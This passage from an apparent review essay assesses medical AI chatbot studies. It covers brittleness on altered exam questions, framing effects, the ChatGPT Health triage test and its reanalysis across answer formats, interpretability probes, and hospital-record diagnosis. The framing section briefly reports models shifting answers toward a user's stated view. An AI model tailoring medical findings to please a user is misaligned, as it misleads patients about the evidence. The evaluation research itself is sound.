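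This is good evidence that exam scores overstate what models can do with images. It is weaker evidence for another of the paper's claims, that models change their answers after trivial changes to the question, because most of the models coped with reordered options when the image was included. With the image, shuffling the options raised GPT-5's score from 66 to 71 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also did slightly better, and only o4-mini did worse, by about 3 points. Without the image, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score from 38 to 32 percent, a difference of ten questions. Replacing all the wrong options raised GPT-5's score with the image to 91 percent, as one would expect when the wrong options become easier to reject.

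### Asking whether a treatment works, or doesn't

Unlike shuffled answer options, leading questions do come up when patients use chatbots. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to pairs of questions such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair using the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then judged whether the two answers agreed about what the trials had found.

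The answers agreed 72.0 percent of the time when the questions had opposite framings, and 76.2 percent of the time when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Opposite framing therefore lowered agreement by about 4 points, which is statistically clear because the study is large. Chance variation was a bigger problem, since the answers disagreed nearly a quarter of the time even when the question was the same.

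The gap grew to almost 8 points in four-message conversations in which the user cited a friend's experience and then announced a decision. This looks more like a tendency to agree with the user than a failure to recognise unfamiliar cases, but it is still brittleness as defined here, assuming a competent clinician would report the same trial results to an optimist and a pessimist. Not every disagreement between paired answers is a mistake, because some pairs asked whether studies showed a treatment to be "good" or "harmful", and accurate replies to those questions might emphasise different findings.

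Yun and colleagues had expected framing to matter more in plain language than in technical language, but found no such difference. This offers only limited reassurance about lay users. The researchers compared plain questions with other plain questions, and technical ones with technical ones, so they didn't test whether a plain question gets the same answer as its technical equivalent. The models were also given the trial summaries, which a person describing a stomach ache can't provide.

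### How often does a real message contain such a twist?

Taken together, these experiments make it hard to deny that models up to 2025 were brittle in some ways. The mARC-QA result includes doctors, MedEinst doesn't depend on an odd answer option, and the framing study uses questions that patients might actually ask. None of them tells us how much brittleness costs real users. For any one kind of change, that cost is roughly

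loss = p × d

where d is the fall in accuracy when the change occurs and p is the share of real conversations in which it occurs. Altered exam questions give an estimate of d for changes that a researcher chose because they seemed likely to cause trouble. They give no estimate of p. If d is 30 points, the loss is 1.5 points when 5 percent of conversations contain such a change, and 18 points when 60 percent do.

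The Oxford trial suggests that p may be small for common complaints. GPT-4o lost at least 26 points when Bedi and colleagues removed the right option, yet it nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full Oxford scenarios, though these were tidy text. GPT-4o may have shown the same weakness when it advised one Oxford user to rest in a dark room, since the user's stiff neck should have outweighed the familiar pattern of migraine.

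Researchers could look for more such cases among the published Oxford conversations. They could select those in which the user supplied every decisive fact, send the user's messages to the model many times, and ask doctors to answer them too. The share that doctors got right and the model got wrong would be a much better estimate of how much brittleness harms the public than any score on altered exam questions.

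## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its repetition in other formats

Part of a chatbot's measured failure can also come from the test, rather than from its medical competence or its exchange with a user. This can happen when researchers require an answer in a form that doesn't suit the advice, or mark reasonable advice as wrong. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT for health questions, centres on this possibility. One team found that it missed about half of the emergencies in a set of written cases, and another team then gave the same cases to other models in several answer formats.

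### What the 52 percent figure counts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, which produced 960 responses.

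Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the reference answers. They chose among four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

ChatGPT Health did better with moderately urgent cases than at the extremes. Among vignettes with a single accepted answer, it was right in 93 percent of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77 percent when the visit should be within 48 hours. It was right in 35 percent of responses about patients who could stay at home and 48 percent of those about emergencies. In the other 51.6 percent of emergency responses, it under-triaged the patient by choosing a less urgent level than the physicians had. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public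 Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, repeats this result as a rate for "true emergencies" in general.

The 51.6 percent is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with objective data | 13 of 16 |
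| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with objective data | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the headline figure mostly reflects one scenario. In all 33, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Before publication, an anonymous reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged these correctly in all 128 responses. Including them would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17 percent. Both percentages depend on the few scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate for emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger depends on how the illness will develop.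 The results fit this explanation, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt told the model to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D, and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. No user took part, so a failed interaction can't explain the errors.

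The same reviewer had suggested letting the model answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tested no other prompts and had chosen the fixed format to make scoring reproducible. They acknowledged as a limitation that the format might miss more hedged advice. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real users would supply less complete information. They don't seem to have published a reply to the later repetition, so this exchange in the peer review file is their closest response to the question of format.

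### The same asthma patient with and without a letter

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two studies in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. For the first, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered patient-style messages, either under exam-style rules like those of the original test or with no rules. The models were right 63.6 percent of the time with the rules and 70.1 percent without.

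The largest effect came from one asthma scenario, which each model answered 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in free text. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right in all 25 runs in both formats.

Three of the models could evidently judge this patient correctly, but having to answer with a letter hid this. The letter requirement had this effect only with certain wordings. In a smaller part of the study that also required a letter, all five models were right in every run when the case was a short patient-style message, but GPT-5.2 failed all five runs when the case was in the structured form of the original test.

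Different models failed on another asthma patient. On the symptoms-only asthma vignette from the original test, with its exact prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7. We therefore can't conclude from the first scenario that GPT models need free text and Claude models don't.

Claude Opus made another kind of error on the symptoms-only DKA vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a reassuring remark from family or friends, but in only one of the eight that included one. The symptoms were the same, and the remark should not have changed a competent doctor's recommendation. This looks like brittleness, though the model answered each variant only once.

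### The original vignettes in four formats

The second study used all 60 original vignettes, each in the variant with no reassuring remark and no obstacle to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the latest four Claude and Gemini models from the first study. They asked a language model to rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Two other language-model runs assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

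| Format | Answers within the accepted range | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, unchanged | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer rules removed, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Removing the answer rules from the original prompt made no clear difference to overall accuracy. With patient wording, models scored almost 6 points lower in free text than when they had to choose a letter. The free-text formats also did worst in the emergency column, which covers the same four vignettes as the original 51.6 percent figure. If the original format had made these models look more dangerous than they were, their emergency results should have improved in free text.

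The differences of about 3 points in overall accuracy are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Those tests treat each pairing of a model and a vignette as an independent observation, but all six models answered the same 60 vignettes, and the vignettes come in pairs, with each pair describing the same patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to correct for it.

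Changing the instructions could shift the scores more than changing the format did. In a single run, a longer instruction told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and distinguish how serious a condition was from how soon it needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2 percent on the patient messages in free text to 90.0 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8 to 66.7 percent. The instruction also required the models to choose one of four named levels, so we can't attribute these changes to the clinical advice.

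### Why the two studies point in different directions

Free-text answers improved performance in the first study and worsened it in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. The first study used different, sparser cases. It also removed both the answer format and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) at once. Most important, in their view, someone had to interpret each free-text answer to assign it one of four triage levels, whereas a letter answer needed no interpretation.

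That third reason can explain why free text scored badly in the second study, but it can't by itself explain the reversal, because in both studies language models judged the prose and researchers read the letters directly. Differences between the cases seem a more likely cause. In the first study, the DKA patient had gone three days without insulin and had vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity-smelling breath. Anyone advising that patient would write "go to the emergency department", which is easy for a judge to score. The original DKA patient was thirsty and slightly nauseated. A model writing freely about this milder case has more reason to add conditions, and the judge then has to decide which part of the answer counts.

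An earlier version of the paper reported only the first study. Its title said that evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The current title says "not only model capability" and that format "shapes" the measured failure. The change was necessary because the second study contradicted the general claim that natural conversation improves triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that, because each format produced a new response, their design can't separate format's effect on the model's advice from its effect on how the judges scored that advice.

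### Did the format cause ChatGPT Health's errors?

The team didn't rerun ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they used its original answers to the same 60 variants for comparison. 80 percent of those answers were within the accepted range. It under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, so they argue that an under-triage rate of 25 percent is a fairer comparison than 51.6 percent.

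The smaller figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should. ChatGPT Health got only one of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma vignette right, and the team happened to use that one. Race, gender, reassuring remarks and obstacles to care had no statistically clear effect on under-triage in the original test, so the 64 responses are a better guide than the four to how ChatGPT Health handles these patients.

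The asthma vignette with objective data is more informative. On the unchanged prompt, the six newer models recommended emergency care in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. All the models had to answer in the same format, so the format can't account for the difference. The cause may be the model, which Ramaswamy and colleagues say was a small version of GPT-5, or the way OpenAI configured the product.

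ChatGPT Health's explanations also suggest that the letter did not hide better advice. The prompt asked for the explanation before the letter. In the examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues print, ChatGPT Health wrote that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences and should be evaluated promptly. In the other case, it identified early or mild DKA but advised medical evaluation soon. Both explanations agree with the letter for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A free-text test might still have produced different advice, but this evidence suggests that ChatGPT Health was weak at triage in these two cases, as were the models tested without users in the Oxford trial.

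### Advice that fits none of the four levels

The newer models' scores depend heavily on how their free-text answers are marked. Their typical advice to the patient with symptoms of DKA was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies. They often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale has no level for "today". In the patient-wording format, all the answers to emergency cases that the judges marked as under-triage were at that level.

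The judges disagreed over such answers. When the models received the DKA vignette in its original wording without the answer rules, one judge counted 1 of 6 answers as emergency advice and the other counted 5 of 6.

By a keyword count, 60 percent of the 720 free-text answers to patient messages recommended more urgent care if something the model didn't know turned out to be true, and 37 percent asked the patient a direct question. In real use, the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment. In such a test, a model could ask questions and revise its advice without the uncertainties of a simulated patient.

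However, they go too far when they describe the advice behind the letter and the prose as identical. The forced-letter reply contained only one letter, so nobody can compare its advice with that of the longer answer. A model that can't attach conditions may choose the emergency department as the safer option. If so, the format changed the recommendation as well as the score. Researchers could test this by asking for a letter right after the model writes its free-text answer.

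Conditional advice may also be worse for patients than an instruction to seek emergency care now. It leaves them to make the final decision, when they may not own a ketone meter or may misjudge which part of the advice applies. Participants in the Oxford trial were poor at picking out the right medical condition from several suggestions, and patients could have the same difficulty with a plan that has several branches. A physician may reasonably judge such a plan safe from reading it, but no test with lay users has shown that they can follow it safely.

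Researchers can record vague answers separately, as *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* does for respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave no explicit recommendation in 2 of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 3 and Grok 4.1 in 6. In high-risk cases, the three models still under-triaged in 4, 8 and 11 of 50 responses respectively, so some under-triage remains even when vague answers have their own category.

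### When a clinician disagrees with the answer key

A physician on Fraile Navarro's team also read 24 model answers without seeing the judges' scores. Of the 23 answers with a usable rating, the physician rated 20 clinically safe. In a second review of 15 contested answers, the physician agreed with at least one judge on all 15 about what the model had literally recommended. But the care the physician would have chosen fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of them. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the right care, not how to read the answer.

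This is one physician's opinion of a sample chosen to include difficult answers, and it can't overturn reference answers on which three physicians had agreed closely. It is more persuasive for some vignettes than others. In the asthma vignette with objective data, the patient has low blood oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues take as signs of impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version omits those results but is still labeled an emergency, although the patient can speak in full sentences and has had partial relief from an inhaler. The physician disagreed with the emergency label for both versions, and the case against it is stronger for the one without the results.

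With the original prompt, all eight errors that the newer models made on the emergency vignettes came from that symptoms-only asthma vignette. If emergency care is not the only defensible answer there, these models made no clear emergency errors in the original format. ChatGPT Health's errors would remain, because it also got 13 of 16 asthma responses wrong when the results were included.

### Looking inside three smaller models

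In a companion analysis, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in a model the answer format has its effect. They used the same 60 vignettes with three open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. The models were the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and Qwen3-8B, all much smaller than the models in the two studies above.

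The researchers broke each model's internal activity into components, called features, and picked out three that responded to medical text but rarely to other text. These features responded strongly while the model processed the case, but were inactive in all 60 cases just before it produced its answer letter. The features most active at that point mostly responded to the multiple-choice instructions.

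The team also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the models' internal activity whether a case may need emergency care. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so guessing would score 50 percent. The probes scored 95 to 100 percent while the models processed the case. Just before the models gave their answer letter, the probes scored 87 percent for the smaller Gemma model, 84 percent for the larger one and 53 percent for Qwen.

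The fading of the urgency signal can't explain why the formats gave different results, although it seems to show the model judging urgency correctly and then losing that judgement when it has to pick a letter. The signal faded about as much just before a free-text answer, with scores of 88, 80 and 49 percent. Qwen also chose an acceptable letter about three-quarters of the time, so information about urgency must have reached its answer in some way the probe didn't detect.

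The similar activity during the case also partly results from the study's design. These models process text from beginning to end, so multiple-choice instructions placed after a case can't change how the model processed the case. The researchers acknowledge this and ran several checks to separate it from their other findings. The probe scores may also be too high because each patient appears in two vignettes and the researchers held out only one vignette at a time. The probe had therefore usually trained on the same patient with the same reference answer.

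With patient wording, the smaller Gemma was right 55 percent of the time when it answered with a letter and 72 percent in free text. The larger Gemma did better with the letter, scoring 82 percent compared with 72 percent in free text. Qwen also did better with the letter, but the difference could be chance. When the researchers rearranged which letter stood for which level of care, the smaller Gemma's letter score rose to 70 percent, almost the same as in free text, so the original arrangement had understated this model's competence.

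A similar gap between a model's internal information and its answers also appears without a multiple-choice format. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 cases and let it answer freely. It detected 65 of 144 hazards, or 45 percent, while a probe of its internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 98 percent. They describe this as a gap of 53 points, but the percentages measure different things, because the probe's score reflects how well it ranked cases, while the model had to decide on each one.

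The probe may also have detected who wrote the text. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the doctor's writing from the patients' would score about 83 percent by the same measure.

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model use this information by altering its internal activity as it answered. Their most successful method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. In the companion analysis, similar changes to the smaller Gemma altered at most 2 of 60 answers. Detecting urgency inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model could act on it if the test used another format.

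## Real hospital records in place of written cases

Hospital records are messier than written test cases. They contain abbreviations, irrelevant normal results and notes by several people. A model can read them without a lay user involved, so they offer another test of brittleness.

### Llama 2 and 2,400 patients with abdominal pain

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the records of 2,400 patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The models worked through each case in steps.

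1. The model received the history of present illness, a doctor's account of how the symptoms began and developed.
2. It wrote down its thoughts and requested a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan.
3. A program looked up the result in the patient's record and returned it. If the record had no such result, the program told the model so.
4. The model went on requesting results until it was ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. If it named several diagnoses, only the first counted.

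In a second version, the model received all the relevant information at once. The researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions and any mention of the diagnosis from both versions.

The database's terms of use didn't allow the researchers to send records to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested only models they could run themselves. All five were versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Two of them, trained specially on medical text, couldn't follow the instructions for requesting tests. The other three had the following accuracy.

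| Model | All information given | Model requests information | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |

Four hospital doctors who had all the information diagnosed 80 of the patients with about 89 percent accuracy. The five models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower on the same patients.

As in the tests with simulated patients, accuracy fell even though no lay user was involved, and the models often did not request necessary information. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64 percent of patients, although the guidelines for all four conditions recommend one.

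The best evidence of brittleness comes from tests that varied the order and amount of information. When Hager and colleagues reordered the examination, laboratory results and scans without changing their content, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points. Its accuracy rose by 21.6 points when it was given the laboratory results without the examination or scans. A competent doctor would be unlikely to get worse at diagnosing pancreatitis after also reading the scan report. The models could process only about 2,400 words at a time, which may explain some of these differences, although the average case fitted within that limit.

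Much of the rest looks like plain weakness, because Llama 2 did poorly on clean inputs too. It scored 58.4 percent on MedQA's exam questions, slightly below the usual pass mark, while GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent. The researchers also showed the models laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked whether each result was below, within or above the range. Llama 2 Chat recognised 26.5 percent of the low results, fewer than it would have by guessing.

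### Newer models on the same patients

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, gave newer models the same task of requesting information. They added a more structured procedure, access to guidelines and research papers, and a library of lessons the system had drawn from earlier patients. With the strongest models, the system correctly diagnosed 90.4 percent of the 80 patients. The doctors, who received all the information at the start instead of having to ask for it, correctly diagnosed 88.8 percent.

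The library makes this result hard to interpret. In a larger sample of 400 patients, the system's accuracy averaged 11.2 percent higher than under the original procedure and 9.1 percent higher than without the library, so most of the gain came from the library. The library's lessons all came from patients with one of the same four diseases, so the system could learn which diagnoses to expect. Hager and colleagues had mixed in patients with other conditions to keep the doctors from noticing this pattern.

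The system learned more than the four answers, though. Ren and colleagues also tested it on patients from a Chinese hospital who had liver abscesses or urinary tract infections, neither of which was in the library. Accuracy was 17.1 percent higher than under the original procedure, and the library accounted for only 4.5 percent.

Llama 2's low scores on these patients therefore did not reflect a limit of language models in general. It is less clear whether newer models are as brittle, because nobody seems to have repeated the tests of order and amount on them.

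### o1 and two doctors in the emergency department

A later study used records from the same Boston hospital and reached a much more favourable conclusion. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on 76 emergency patients. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and the doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors then scored the lists without knowing their source. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

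The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), lists what o1 and the doctors received. It reports results for 79 patients, so the percentages below come from the published version.

| Point of care | Information recorded at that point | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | Age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, means of arrival, urgency score, nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
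| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's medical decision-making | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than the first doctor and 13 more than the second. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission.

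This is good evidence that o1 was not brittle on records of this kind, because it did at least as well as the doctors who read them. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, similarly argues that the models' diagnostic performance is not just an artefact of vignettes but "holds with real clinical data" (interview with Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*).

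The result is narrower than some of the publicity suggested. The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Longer lists may have given the model an advantage, as in the Oxford trial. The scorers gave the same mark only 54 percent of the time before they settled their differences. All the patients had been admitted to hospital, so the study can't show whether o1 would recognise someone who could safely go home.

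In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, similarly objected to a press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, when its task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency decisions are often about triage, disposition and immediate treatment.

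### Did the models improve, or did the task get easier?

We can't answer this by comparing the two studies' percentages, because the tasks differed in almost every respect. Hager's models had to request results and commit to one diagnosis, and the researchers had removed the doctors' conclusions from the records. o1 could name five diagnoses, and the notes it received included the doctors' conclusions.

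Llama 2 did far worse than doctors when both had all the information, whereas o1 did as well as the doctors in its study or better. Those doctors read the same notes as o1 and were marked as leniently, so an easier task can't explain why o1 matched or beat doctors when Llama 2 didn't. Much of the early failure on records therefore seems to have been specific to older models. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the two studies had different doctors diagnosing different illnesses.

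### The work a clinician has already done

Clinicians select the information that goes into a clinical note. Before o1 received the triage record, a nurse had asked the patient what was wrong, measured the vital signs and decided what to write down. The later notes also contained the doctors' reasoning, and an "assessment and plan" normally names the diagnoses the doctor suspects. A model can score well on such a note by repeating those diagnoses.

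The two doctors could have copied conclusions from the record too, so copying doesn't explain o1's lead. The lead was also largest at triage, where the record contained the fewest conclusions to copy. But because o1 could copy them, 81.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often it would have found the diagnosis from the patient's own account.

Even with the diagnosis deleted, a record is still filtered through doctors' judgment. Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so a test for pancreatic enzymes suggests that someone was considering pancreatitis. In Hager's study, even the reply that a scan was unavailable could be a clue. The histories in that study also came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which tested GPT-4 and other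 early chatbots on rare diseases, acknowledges that discharge summaries might make the diagnosis obvious even though the researchers had removed it from 15 hospital cases.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of how much a doctor's reasoning can help models. The researchers gave models the evidence from 194 real emergency cases in steps, such as a laboratory result followed by a scan. After each step, the model ranked a short list of possible diagnoses. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning ended with the right diagnosis ranked first in 70.1 percent of cases, and in 88.1 percent when the researchers added a doctor's comments on what each piece of evidence implied. The comments contained no new clinical facts.

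Part of the 18-point gain came from hints. One comment explained why pulmonary embolism was the least likely diagnosis on the list, and the researchers accept that such remarks may direct the model to the right answer. A doctor's assessment in an emergency record can do the same, so the gain is relevant to Brodeur's results.

Rodman told Narang that models are really good at "integrating information that a physician curates from other sources". He also said that they are good at collecting information verbally from a patient, but his study didn't test that, and the results with simulated patients give reason to doubt it.

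### Longer notes and stricter marking

The same researchers also tested eight models on the records of nearly 4,000 emergency visits. The model reads the current complaint together with notes that can include discharge summaries, imaging reports and specialists' opinions, according to *MedGuideX* (2026), which reuses this test. Some notes come from the patient's previous hospital visit, so the model has to work out what is still relevant. These records are closer to unedited ones than anything in Hager's study.

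GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was again the best model, giving the exact diagnosis for 39.9 percent of visits. Mehandru and colleagues conclude that all the models were wrong more than half the time under realistic conditions. This result is not directly comparable with o1's 81.6 percent, because GPT-5.2 had one attempt to match the hospital's billing code, whereas o1 could list five diagnoses and needed only a close match.

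The score rose only to 45.1 percent when the researchers accepted any diagnosis in the correct one of 530 broad categories, so requiring the exact code wasn't the only problem. But no doctors attempted the same task, so we can't tell whether the models were brittle or the hospital's recorded diagnosis was hard to predict from these notes.

The models were right more often about disposition, which covers decisions such as whether to admit or discharge a patient. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning matched the hospital's decision in 71.5 percent of visits. The errors resembled those of consumer chatbots. On a combined measure of disposition and diagnosis, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning scored 87 percent for the more seriously ill patients and 37 percent for the less seriously ill. Mehandru and colleagues call this pattern systematic over-triage.

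### Back pain described in one sentence or 33 items

A study of back pain comes closer to measuring what a clinician's questions and examination add. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 160 outpatients at a Beijing hospital, 20 for each of eight causes of low back pain. The models first received only the main complaint. In a second test, they received a 33-item questionnaire covering symptoms, medical history and physical examination findings.

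Each time, the model first had to decide whether the problem was musculoskeletal, and if not, which department should see the patient. For musculoskeletal problems, it then named the most likely diagnosis. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Task | Model | Main complaint only | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, 160 patients | DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| Triage, 160 patients | ChatGPT 5.1 | 75.6 | 93.1 |
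| Diagnosis, 120 musculoskeletal patients | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.3 | 76.7 |
| Diagnosis, 120 musculoskeletal patients | ChatGPT 5.1 | 35.0 | 87.5 |

ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy rose by more than 50 points with no change to the model or the patients. It evidently had the medical knowledge to use the extra facts, which fits the interaction explanation. But better conversation could not supply all of those facts. The questionnaire included the result of raising the patient's straightened leg and whether tapping the spine hurt, which a person typing at home may be unable to report reliably.

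DeepSeek was 13 points better than ChatGPT at diagnosis from the complaint alone, but 11 points worse with the questionnaire. A hospital that chose a model by its score on full records could therefore pick the worse one for patients' first messages.

Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that damages bone and can first appear as ordinary back pain, remained difficult to triage. With the questionnaire, ChatGPT triaged 60 percent of these patients correctly and DeepSeek 55 percent, each only a little better than before. Ma and colleagues note that the diagnosis depends heavily on blood tests, imaging and often a biopsy, which are usually unavailable at a first visit. Doctors didn't answer from the same limited information, so these results are not clear evidence of brittleness. The errors are still a safety problem if a patient takes the advice as reassurance.

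More information made the models worse at triaging patients whose cancer had spread to the spine. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent, and ChatGPT's fell to 85. This resembles Llama 2's trouble with additional test results, but the marking may partly explain the drop. The researchers classed these tumours as musculoskeletal and myeloma as non-musculoskeletal, although the two cancers can cause the same symptoms. If a model read about fatigue, suspected myeloma and referred the patient to a blood specialist, it would have been marked wrong, even though the referral might have led to cancer tests.

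Although the patients were real, the input was almost as tidy as a vignette. The researchers selected patients with complete records and a definite diagnosis, copied the facts into a template and translated them from Chinese into English. Even the main complaint came from the clinical record, not from a message the patient had typed.

None of these studies gave a model the patient's own words. A hospital could record what patients say on arrival, with their consent, and give a model either the transcript or the nurse's note about the same patient. Doctors who hadn't met the patients would read the same two versions. If the model scored lower on the transcripts, comparing its results with the doctors' would help to show whether the cause was brittleness or the absence of facts that only the nurse had obtained.

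## Physicians who consult a chatbot

Lay users in the Oxford trial often left out decisive facts and were barely better than chance at picking the right condition from the chatbot's suggestions. Physicians should do better at both, because they know which facts matter and are trained to judge a reply. If physicians with a chatbot still do worse than the chatbot alone, the cause is more likely to be what they ask it to do, or how they use its answer, than poor descriptions of symptoms.

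### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

The best-known trial of this kind took place in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. They randomly assigned half the physicians to use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and told the other half not to use language models. The cases described real patients, with examination findings and laboratory results. They had never been public, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training.

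Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave the GPT-4 group a median score of 76 percent and the other group 74 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, its median score was 92 percent.

Transcripts survived for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had consulted the chatbot. GPT-4 could produce good answers from the full facts, so most of its advantage seems to have disappeared in the exchange, which fits interaction failure. Where in the exchange this happened is less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed, including that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to a first impression, or dismissed correct suggestions that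 contradicted it. The review notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

### Did the comparison favour the model?

The model on its own had a better prompt. The researchers refined it over several rounds, using established prompting advice, and submitted it with the case and all the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting, and only 3 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 used language models every week. A physician who asks only what can cause a lacy rash will probably get a less useful answer than a researcher who pastes in the whole case. If this happened often, part of the gap between 76 and 92 percent came from the physicians' questions rather than a failure to accept good advice. That would still be interaction failure, but a ready-made prompt might fix it.

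The scoring probably favoured the model too. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. The 19 points were divided as follows.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 12 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
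| Next steps | 2 |

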